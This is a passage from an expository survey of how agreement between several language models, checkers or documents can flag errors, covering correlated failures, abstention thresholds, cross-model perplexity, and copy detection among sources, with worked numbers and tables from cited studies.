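Ding's chance figures allow for each model's tendency to favour certain option letters, so they are a fairer baseline than random choice. The excess over chance is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. On these shared errors, GPT-4.1 repeated its answer in about 85% of its samples and the Claude models in about 78%, so requiring high self-consistency as well as agreement would still mean accepting many of them. All four models missed six of the questions, and on one of those they all chose D where the answer key had B. The key may be wrong there and the models right.

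### What pairwise correlations leave out

Suppose a third checker joins the pair in the running example, with the same error rates and a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. The number of false claims that all three accept could range from 2, if the overlaps between pairs fall almost entirely on different claims, to 31, if the third checker accepts every false claim that the other two both accept. Every error rate and pairwise correlation is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use them to calculate how safe a unanimous verdict is.

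*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* proves this for any group of three or more models. To measure the effect, it tested 67 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.1% of problems, and one fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%.

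Every model was marked wrong on these 17 problems, so no way of voting or choosing among the models could exceed 94.8% accuracy. A program graded the answers by matching them against a key, and the best model scored only 83.6%, so some of the 17 failures may be correct answers written in a form that didn't match the key. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, where the code was tested by running it, 18 models all failed the same 5.

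The paper explains the gap with a *common-shock* model, in which some questions defeat every model and the models err independently on the rest. Fitted to the running example, this means that 27 of the 300 false claims fool every checker, and each checker accepts 12% of the others. Similarly, every checker rejects 30 of the 700 true claims, and each rejects 6% of the others. If a claim needs the approval of every checker, the results are as follows:

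| Checkers | True accepted | False accepted | Selective risk | False accepted if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 60 | 8.7% | 60 |
| 2 | 592 | 31 | 5.0% | 12 |
| 3 | 557 | 28 | 4.7% | 2 |
| 5 | 492 | 27 | 5.3% | fewer than 1 |
| 9 | 384 | 27 | 6.6% | fewer than 1 |

A third checker removes only a few more false claims, and later ones remove almost none. Each added checker still withholds some true claims, so going beyond three makes the system answer less often and raises its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong.

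### Wrong together, or wrong in the same way

If a checker can only accept or reject, its only possible error on a false claim is to accept it, so checkers that are all wrong also agree. On open questions, several models may all be wrong and still give different answers. An agreement rule then correctly abstains, and it accepts a wrong answer only when the models' wrong answers match.

Judges can all be wrong without giving the same wrong verdict, even when only three verdicts are possible. All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 items. They were unanimous on 319 items and all right on 290 of those, so they gave the same wrong verdict on only 29. Under a unanimity rule, the panel would have abstained on the other 22. Likewise, all 67 models failed the same 17 mathematics problems, so they gave a unanimous wrong answer on at most 17, and perhaps fewer, because they may have given different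 wrong answers. The number of wrong majorities could exceed 17, because a majority can agree on a wrong answer even when some models are right.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured both kinds of failure with 38 models and ten benchmarks. They formed panels of five models that answered only when enough members gave the same answer. Typical panels had these results per 100 questions:

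| Matching answers required | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Wrong as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 15% |
| 4 of 5 | 51.8 | 5.7 | 42.5 | 10% |
| 5 of 5 | 28.2 | 1.9 | 69.9 | 6% |

Raising the requirement from three matching answers to four loses 2.8 right answers for every wrong one avoided, and raising it from four to five loses 6.2. Requiring all five to match is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses more than about 6 times as many points as a right one earns.

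Results differ greatly between the benchmarks behind these averages, and a quorum that is very safe on one can be useless on another. On AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, majorities were right on 71.0% of questions and wrong on only 0.5%. On the remaining questions, the models were often wrong but seldom gave the same wrong number. On Humanity's Last Exam, majorities were right on 12.4% of questions and wrong on 47.0%, so an answer with majority support was usually wrong.

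### Mixing model families

Developers often try to reduce shared errors by choosing a checker from another company or model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They gave the models true and false claims from five datasets and used two types of probe to read each model's verdicts from its internal activations. A *mass-mean* probe is based on the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a *logistic* probe is a standard fitted classifier.

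| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the correlation with both types of probe, but false agreement fell by less than a point with one type and rose slightly with the other. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so a modest reduction in correlation has a small effect. The comparison was also slightly unfair to mixed pairs, because two families had only one model each, and those less accurate than average models could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, mixing families reduced false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and left it at 8.4% with logistic probes. False agreement in individual pairs ranged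 from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether it mixed families.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about mixing model families. They had one model solve a problem and a judge, sometimes the same model, decide whether the solution was correct. They then measured how much accuracy would improve if the system kept only the solutions that the judge accepted. The improvement was largest when the judge came from a different family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model judged its own work. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

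The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Gorbett and colleagues used claims that neither model had written, while Lu and colleagues had models judge answers that they or related models had produced. A model that made a mistake while solving a problem is likely to accept the same reasoning when it checks the solution. Lu and colleagues suggest that self-checking also added little because many newer models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

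Model family is only a rough guide to how differently two models behave. In the nine-judge panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Tieman and Markou therefore measured difference directly, using a method that needs no labelled answers. They tested how much better two models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts compressed together than separately, after correcting for length and the mix of characters. Responses with similar structure compress well together.

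Under majority voting, panels chosen for diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. They also gave slightly more right answers. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers only because they answered fewer questions. Diversity kept some right answers, as well as wrong ones, from reaching four votes. When both kinds of panel answered the same share of questions, the difference nearly disappeared (5.0 against 5.1 wrong answers).

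### Testing checkers with opposite claims

Measuring false agreement normally requires labelled claims. Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some of it without labels, using pairs of opposite claims such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a checker that accepts both has made an error. If two checkers each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is.

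Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The check detects these 6, so it shows that false agreement is at least 6%, when it is actually 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one checker accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. When both do this, Gorbett and colleagues call it a *shared flip*. It looks exactly like correct agreement, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave every verdict unchanged.

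With the models' own yes-or-no answers, the check found 71 to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this was because the models said yes too readily and so often contradicted themselves. Raising the threshold for a yes to correct for this lowered the range to 30 to 78%. With probes, the check found 5 to 77%. A checker trained to give consistent answers will produce few contradictions however many errors it makes, so a result near zero doesn't mean that two checkers share few errors. The guarantee also fails if both claims in a pair are true or both are false, which could easily happen if a model writes the opposites.

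A system can withhold any claim whose opposite it would also accept. This does not catch errors where the models agree in accepting a false claim and rejecting its true opposite. Finding those errors requires labelled claims or a better checker.

### A better checker or a more different one

A developer can use the formula for false agreement to compare two replacements for the second checker, one whose errors are less correlated with the first checker's and one that accepts fewer false claims. In this comparison, the first checker stays the same, every checker accepts 90% of true claims, and both must accept a claim for it to pass.

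| Second checker | True accepted | False accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of false claims, ρ = 0.4 | 592 | 31 | 5.0% |
| Accepts 20% of false claims, ρ = 0.2 | 580 | 22 | 3.6% |
| Accepts 10% of false claims, ρ = 0.4 | 592 | 20 | 3.3% |
| Accepts 5% of false claims, ρ = 0.4 | 592 | 13 | 2.2% |

Halving the second checker's false acceptance rate helps slightly more than halving the correlation, and it withholds no extra true claims. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared probes with the models' own answers. Mass-mean probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the product p₁·p₂, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes had the advantage of being trained on labelled claims.

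Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, but choosing them can still reduce false agreement. If both checkers' false acceptance rates fall from 20% to 10% and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of false claims that both accept falls from 10.4% to 6.4%. The second checker becomes less useful, however, because it misses 64% of the first one's errors instead of 52%.

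The case for combining different models is strongest when they are equally good. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* compared three samples from the best model with single answers from three different models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 between the samples and 0.42 between the models, and the mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. Mixing models of unequal quality reduced accuracy. Across all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, majority voting was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix.

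The last row of the table shows that adding a weaker checker can do more harm than good. The better checker alone would accept 630 true claims and 15 false ones, a selective risk of 2.3%. Requiring the weaker checker to agree removes one or two of those false claims but withholds 38 more true ones.

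## Disagreement between models as a reason to abstain

If one model names Jon Fosse as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and another names Haruki Murakami, at least one of them is wrong, because the prize had a single winner. If both name Murakami, both are wrong, but comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. A system that abstains whenever two models differ can therefore avoid mistakes that only one model makes, but not mistakes they share. It will also withhold some right answers, because disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong.

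Suppose a first model answers 1,000 questions, 800 of them correctly. The system accepts an answer only if a second model gives the same one. The second model matches 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | First model alone | Only answers the second model repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed on | 800 | 720 |
| Wrong answers passed on | 200 | 60 |
| Coverage | 100% | 78% |
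| Selective risk | 20% | 7.7% |

Abstaining when the two models disagree removes 140 of the 200 errors but also withholds 80 right answers. The models share the other 60 errors, so comparing their answers can't reveal them.

Gorbett and colleagues measured what share of the more accurate checker's errors a second checker exposes by disagreeing. The share averaged 39 to 43% for probes, depending on the type, but was often much lower for the models' own yes-or-no answers, partly because the models said yes too readily. In the median pair of models, disagreement exposed 16% of the better model's errors on a set of sentence pairs and 1% on film reviews. On the three harder datasets, where half of all claims were false, 8 to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, even after a correction for this bias towards yes.

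They also trained a classifier to find the false claims among those that both probes accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on datasets it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new ones. It worked just as well with one model's activations as with both. Probes trained to separate true claims from false ones did better, with an AUROC of 0.90, so improving the checker helped more than studying the agreement more closely.

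### Errors that a model repeats

A second model is most useful when the first keeps giving the same wrong answer, because repeated samples then show no sign of trouble. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare two quantities:

own variation = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

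total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

Total uncertainty minus a model's own variation is the extra disagreement between models. If a model answers "Murakami" every time, its own variation is 0. If other models answer "Fosse" and the average similarity is 0.2, total uncertainty is 0.8, so the extra disagreement is also 0.8.

The researchers tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Among the 5% of answers where a model's own samples varied least, the models disagreed clearly more on wrong answers than on right ones. The researchers then compared ten samples from one model with two from each of the five. On average, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC than the model's own variation on every task. The largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, AUROC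 rose from 0.59 to 0.70.

The effect on the answers a system would give was smaller. At 80% coverage, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA but fell from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA.

### Scoring an answer by reading it

The second model doesn't have to write an answer of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer once:

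1. The first model writes an answer.
2. The second model processes the question and that answer in a single pass, without writing anything.
3. At each token of the answer, this pass gives the second model's probability for every token that could have come next.
4. The system turns these probabilities into a score and abstains if the score is too high.

*Cross-model perplexity* measures the second model's surprise at the tokens the first model wrote. If the answer has T tokens and pₜ is the second model's probability for token t, it is

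exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

*Cross-model entropy* measures how unsure the second model is about what should come next, whatever the first model wrote. It is the average over the answer's tokens of

−Σ p(w) log p(w), summed over every possible token w

In one of their examples, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability. If the year is one token and the second model assigns 95% probability to 1941 and 1% each to 1942 and four other years, the perplexity of "1942" is 100, but the entropy is 0.28. If it instead assigns 10% each to ten years, including 1942, perplexity falls to 10 and entropy rises to 2.30. Perplexity is therefore better at detecting that the second model favors a different answer, and entropy is better at detecting that it is uncertain.

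Gorbett and Jana tested seven small models, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, in up to 15 pairs per benchmark. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, TriviaQA a set of trivia questions and GSM8K a set of school mathematics problems. These are the average AUROCs for pairs in which the second model was more than five percentage points more accurate:

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with a passage to read | TriviaQA from memory | GSM8K |
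|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own token entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Whether the second model's own answer matches | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Cross-model perplexity was much better than the first model's own entropy on MMLU, but little or no better elsewhere. Having the second model write its own answer worked far better on mathematics, probably because it has to solve the problem itself instead of following the first model's reasoning.

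The method fails when the second model has the same gaps in its knowledge. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA with passages, the two were almost equally accurate, and cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. For another pair, on MMLU, perplexity was about nine times as high when only the first model was wrong as in the other cases, including those where both were wrong. A perplexity threshold therefore lets shared errors through, just as comparing answers does.

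Perplexity can also be high because the second model would have worded a correct answer differently. When the first model is nearly always wrong, there are too few right answers to separate from the wrong ones. The smallest model solved only 5% of the GSM8K problems, and perplexity was barely better than chance at telling its right and wrong answers apart. Gorbett and Jana did not test a second model that was less accurate than the first.

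### Misquoted scripture

Quotations are a good case for a disagreement rule because each has one correct text. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on Arabic answers in which six models quoted the Qur'an and hadith. Experts found that Llama-3.1-8B had quoted fewer than 5% of verses and 1% of hadiths correctly, while ALLaM-7B, the most accurate on verses, was correct on 84% and 59%.

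In the competition's hardest task, a system receives a misquotation and must supply the exact original or report that no valid correction exists. A single missing word counts as an error. The best team was right on 68.2% of the test cases, compared with the 67.5% that a system would have scored by calling every misquotation uncorrectable.

Competitors had to answer every case. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin added the option to abstain. They combined seven runs from several model families, some from published outputs and some of their own. Their system scored disagreement by how much the runs departed from the majority answer, and abstained when the score was too high. To choose the threshold, they split the labelled cases 60/40 and used a confidence bound on selective risk.

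The system's accuracy passed the reference leaderboard score when it abstained on 14% of cases. At 44% abstention, accuracy reached 94%, so out of every 100 misquotations the system would answer 56 and get about three of those wrong.

These results come from the development set, which has only 50 annotated answers for this task. The leaderboard scores come from a different set, whose labels are not public, so the results are only roughly comparable. The 94% is also less impressive if the right answer in most of the accepted cases is that no correction exists. Separate figures for correctable and uncorrectable misquotations would show whether that is so.

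Checking a citation can be much easier than correcting it. In *Visual Sanad* (2026), models judged from images whether Qur'anic citations were valid. GPT-4o accepted 14.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted none and rejected 0.17% of the valid ones, so a panel of models could improve little on GPT-5.5 alone at that task.

### Deciding whether two answers disagree

Most answers have no single correct wording. Suppose five models answer the Nobel question with "Jon Fosse", "Jon Fosse", "Fosse", "Jon Olav Fosse" and "the Norwegian playwright Jon Fosse". All five are right, but an exact text comparison counts four different answers, and the most common has only two votes. A system that requires three matching answers therefore abstains, even though all five models agree.

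Comparing words more loosely isn't safe either. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) notes that a student's answer can share words with the reference answer but reverse cause and effect, and that a correct answer may use quite different words.

The usual alternative is to compare meaning, as semantic entropy does, by checking whether each answer implies the other. This test treats paraphrases as the same answer, but it also treats answers as different when they differ only in detail. If one model answers that Fosse was born in Haugesund and another that he was born in Norway, the first answer implies the second but not vice versa. *Granuscore* (2026), which measures how specific a text is, gives an example that goes from "He fixed his CUBE road bike using a rusty wrench" to "He fixed his bike using a tool" in four steps. The most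 specific version implies all the others, but none of them implies it.

*Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) deals with this by counting two texts as equivalent if the information in one is a subset of the other. But "Norway" then matches both "Haugesund" and "Bergen", which contradict each other. A system that groups all three and returns "Bergen" accepts a false claim that three sources seem to support. Returning only "Norway", which all three answers support, would be safer but less useful to someone who wanted the town.

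Answers can also agree in part. If one model answers that Fosse won in 2023 and another that he won in 2022, they agree on the winner and disagree on the year. *SAGE-QA* (2026) has a model compare answers with human references on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.80 to 0.94 means substantial overlap with a meaningful omission or addition. A score in that range indicates a difference but doesn't identify it. Splitting each answer into separate claims lets the system accept the winner and withhold the year.

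A matcher makes two kinds of error. If it misses a match, the system abstains needlessly. For example, if two models give the same right answer to 600 of 1,000 questions and the matcher misses 10% of these matches, the system withholds 60 right answers. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that missed matches inflate semantic entropy, particularly for short trivia answers. If the matcher instead treats two different answers as the same, the system counts a disagreement as agreement.

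Comparing answers by meaning is not always better than exact matching. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching of tidied text with a small model that tests for implication between answers. On two sets of short factual questions, AUROC fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method based on agreement. In an audit of 200 pairs the model had matched, 8% were clearly wrong. A different model might do better, but exact matching is a reasonable place to start for names and dates.

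The matcher should check only whether two answers make the same claim, not whether the claim is true. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that paraphrases of one hallucination belong in the same group, even though grouping them makes the model look confident. Separating them because they are false would require already having the correct answer.

Some different answers don't conflict. "Septology" and "Melancholy" are both correct replies to a request for a novel by Fosse. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models worked best when a question had one correct answer and the wrong answers varied. It worked poorly for summaries, since two good summaries of the same article can differ a lot.

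### False alarms, genuine disputes and cost

A weak second model disagrees with many right answers. If the second model in the example above repeated only half of the first model's right answers, and still 30% of the wrong ones, the system would accept 400 right answers and 60 wrong ones. It would remove the same 140 errors as before but withhold 400 right answers instead of 80, and selective risk would be 13% instead of 7.7%.

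A weaker model can still be useful if its disagreement only adjusts a score instead of vetoing the answer. When Hamidieh and colleagues paired Mistral-7B with a single model less than half its size, total uncertainty still had a higher AUROC than the variation among Mistral's own answers. Larger partners helped more on TriviaQA.

Another approach is to have a second model check the answers that the first one flags. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used two models to count hallucinations in 2,989 answers. A specialised detector caught nearly all of them, but 43 to 64% of its flags were false alarms, many of them refusals or incomplete answers. GPT-5 then checked only the flagged answers and discarded the false alarms. *MAM-AI* argues that the audit shares no blind spots with the system it checks because the models come from different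 families, but models from different families often share errors.

Sources may also disagree because the question itself is disputed. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) includes questions on which the four Sunni schools of law differ. Each of the four options is correct for one school, so four models could choose four different options without making a mistake. Attributing each claim to its school removes the conflict, because two schools can hold different rulings. A system that can tell a dispute from an error should report the different positions instead of replying "I don't know".

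The extra computation is harder to avoid. The second model can read the first model's answer in one pass, but writing its own may take a pass for every token. Checking by reading is much less accurate on mathematics, as the table shows. It also can't start until the first model finishes, whereas a second model that writes its own answer can run at the same time.

Some systems save money by calling a second model only when the first model's samples vary. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this skips confident errors, which a second model is best placed to catch. In Ding's audit, gpt-4.1 made about 52 errors per 100 GPQA questions, and about 37 of them were on questions where at least 80% of its samples agreed. A system that called a second model only when agreement fell below 80% would leave those 37 errors unchecked.

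Gorbett and Jana suggest running the low-compute check on every answer and sending only the flagged ones to a check that takes more work, such as human review. This works only as well as the first check does. With an AUROC of 0.62 on GSM8K, perplexity ranks the right answer as more suspicious in 38% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the system would either miss many errors or send many right answers to the reviewer.

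## When documents repeat one another

Documents can share a mistake more directly than models that learned from similar text, because one document may have copied the other. Suppose a search returns ten pages that state the same claim. Their agreement is strong evidence if ten reporters each checked it. But if nine of the pages reprint the tenth, they repeat any mistake in it and add no further evidence for the claim.

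### How ten pages become one source

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared the text of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many copies had their partner outside it. They sorted 150 of the linked pairs by cause, with an AI assistant drafting the labels:

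| Why the two articles match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Two titles with the same owner | 40 |
| Licensed syndication | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished another's article | 1 |
| False match, such as a shared login page | 27 |

Copying is common outside the news too. Two online bookshops that load the same publisher's database will both repeat its errors, such as a wrong author for a book. Language models make copying harder to spot. Metales and colleagues had three models rewrite 200 articles each, with instructions to keep every fact, name and number. Their text detector, which had caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, caught none of the 600 rewrites. A chatbot's answer may also come from the page that seems to confirm it, if that page was in its training data.

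Two sources are *independent by origin* if their support for a claim traces back to separate acts of gathering evidence, such as two interviews, two measurements or two experiments. Ten newspapers that print the same agency story are not independent by this definition, though two separate investigations printed in one newspaper are. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, call the origin of a document's support its *evidence root*. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same test to clinical trials, where a follow-up report or subgroup analysis is not independent of the trial's main paper, even if it is published separately.

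Separate origins don't guarantee conditional independence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that two datasets may sample the same population, that two documents may rely on a common source that neither records, and that people who want to look independent can lie about where their information came from.

Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed an automatic check of the final answer. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several pages that came from the same original source. A reader who counted the citations would have overestimated the support for those answers.

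### How models respond to copies

Metales and colleagues also tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not know the answers, and presented each claim in one or more news reports from invented outlets. In one condition, they told the model in a note that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

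| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

A model should accept a claim equally often whether it sees one report or three reprints of that report. The two small models accepted claims far more often when they saw the reprints, and the note made no significant difference to either. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro should have gone back to accepting about 64% of the claims, but it rejected all of them, along with every true claim about invented people. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

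Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found a similar effect in 13 open models. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible claim was enough to reverse the preference. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a page is also more persuasive when it matches a mistake the model already tended to make. Agreement between a model and a page it has just read is therefore weak corroboration.

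### Working out who copied whom

Long before chatbots, database researchers faced the same problem with websites that contradicted one another, and they developed methods called *truth discovery*. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes how these methods estimate the true values from the sources' reliability, and that reliability from the estimated true values. Rozza and colleagues did the same for language models without labelled questions.

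In the survey's example, three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of them list Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace, so a majority vote selects Kenya. The third lists Hawaii. Because this source agrees with at least one other on four of the other five politicians, truth discovery gives it a higher weight and selects Hawaii.

Copying can make this method fail, because a source that many others copy will seem to have wide agreement. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) illustrates the problem with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. S1 is right about all five scientists. S4 and S5 copy S3, and S5 adds an error of its own.

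| | S1 (all true) | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin (false) |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA | BEA (false) |
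| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington | Washington (false) |

The majority is wrong about three of the five. With only S1, S2 and S3, it would be right about four and tied on Carey.

Dong and colleagues detect the copying from shared errors. Halevy's employer has only one correct value but many possible wrong ones, so two careful, independent sources will often agree on true values but seldom make the same mistake. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, compare this to a teacher who suspects two pupils of copying because they gave the same wrong answers on a quiz.

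Suppose two sources have accuracies A₁ and A₂, there are n equally likely false values, and a copier copies a share c of its values. If the sources are independent, they give the same true value with probability A₁A₂ and the same false value with probability (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n. If the second copies the first, these become

same true value: c·A₁ + (1 − c)·A₁A₂

same false value: c·(1 − A₁) + (1 − c)·(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n

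For two sources that are each 80% accurate, with ten possible false values and a copying share of 80%, the probabilities are as follows:

| | If independent | If one copies the other | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| Same false value | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Different values | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

One shared error is as much evidence of copying as about 20 shared truths.

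In the five-source example, S3 and S4 share two true values and three false ones. If each is 40% accurate, there are five possible false values and copying is as likely as not beforehand, the odds that one copied the other are more than 1,500 to 1. S1 and S2 share three true values and no false ones, and Dong and colleagues put the probability that they are independent at 92%. (They state a copying share of 20% for this calculation, but the arithmetic uses 80%.)

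The method then multiplies each vote by the probability that the source found the value independently. It counts S3 in full, S4 as about 0.2 of a vote and S5 as about 0.04, since S5 matches both of the others. Together they have 1.24 votes, compared with 1.94 for S1 and S2, which corrects the results for DeWitt and Halevy. Carey's result stays wrong because BEA has 1.24 votes and UC Irvine has one. Correcting it takes a second adjustment, which multiplies each vote by log(nA/(1 − A)), the same accuracy weight that Rozza and colleagues use for language models. With accuracies of 97% for S1 and 40% for S3, UC Irvine then wins by about 5.1 to 1.5.

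These calculations assume that the true values are known. In practice, the algorithm starts by assuming that all sources are equally accurate, then repeatedly re-estimates the copying, the true values and the accuracies. It has to account for copying starting in the first round, because otherwise a much-copied source wins the early votes, its errors are accepted as true, and the copies no longer seem to share any errors.

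Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting got 71% of the lists right. Weighting shops by accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copies to 83%, and doing both to 87%. Being copied was no sign of quality, since a vote among the ten most-copied shops was right only 58% of the time.

### Where copy detection fails

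The method relies on shared errors to detect copying. If a site copies a very accurate source, nearly all the values they share are true, so the copying is hard to detect. When the source does make a mistake, the undetected copy counts as a second vote for the wrong value.

It also assumes that independent sources spread their errors evenly over the false values. If 70% of errors are the same popular misconception, two independent sources in the example above will share a false value 2% of the time instead of 0.4%, and a shared error will favour copying by a factor of only 8 instead of 40. An algorithm that still uses 40 will mistake two sources with a common misconception for copiers, then discount their votes on facts that each checked.

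The main obstacle to working out which of a search assistant's sources copied others is that the sources share too few facts. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookshops, only 2,916 had ten or more books in common. Ten web pages found for a single question may share only one claim, which is far too little to establish who copied whom.

Berti-Equille and colleagues list further difficulties. Some sites copy only part of their content. Others copy once and never update, so they gradually diverge from the original. The original may also be missing from the data.

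When there are few shared facts, an alternative is to compare the documents themselves. Since rewriting defeats ordinary text matching, Metales and colleagues measured what share of a report's names, numbers, dates and quotations did not appear in an earlier report on the same topic. Treating reports with less than 40% new items as copies caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of articles in which journalists had reworked the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add new details.

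### Wu's discount for a common origin

If a system knows which documents share an origin, it can group them into blocks and count each block for less. Wu proposes this as part of log-odds pooling. The system adds up the log-odds from the m sources in a block and multiplies the total by

1/(1 + ρ(m − 1))

where ρ is the average correlation between the sources' assertions once the truth of the claim is fixed. Multiplying m by this factor gives the effective number of sources in the block.

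Suppose ten pages carry the same agency story. A claim appears on each page 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and this claim starts with a 20% chance of being true.

| ρ | Discount | Ten pages count as | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 sources | over 99.999% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.8 sources | 79% |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 1.2 sources | 61% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 source | 53% |

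Two pages with separate origins would give 83.5%, more than the ten related pages give when ρ is 0.5 or higher. The discount also applies when sources leave something out, so if ten newspapers with the same owner all omit a story, that counts as little more than one omission.

Wu presents the formula as a heuristic that is exact only when ρ is 0 or 1. Wu did not estimate ρ from data or test the rule for forming blocks, though both can change whether the system accepts a claim. With an acceptance threshold of 75%, the system accepts the claim if ρ is 0.5 and withholds it if ρ is 0.8. If the system fails to recognise one of the ten pages as a copy, that page counts in full, and at a ρ of 0.8 the probability rises from 61% to 88%, above the threshold.

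### Protection against planted pages

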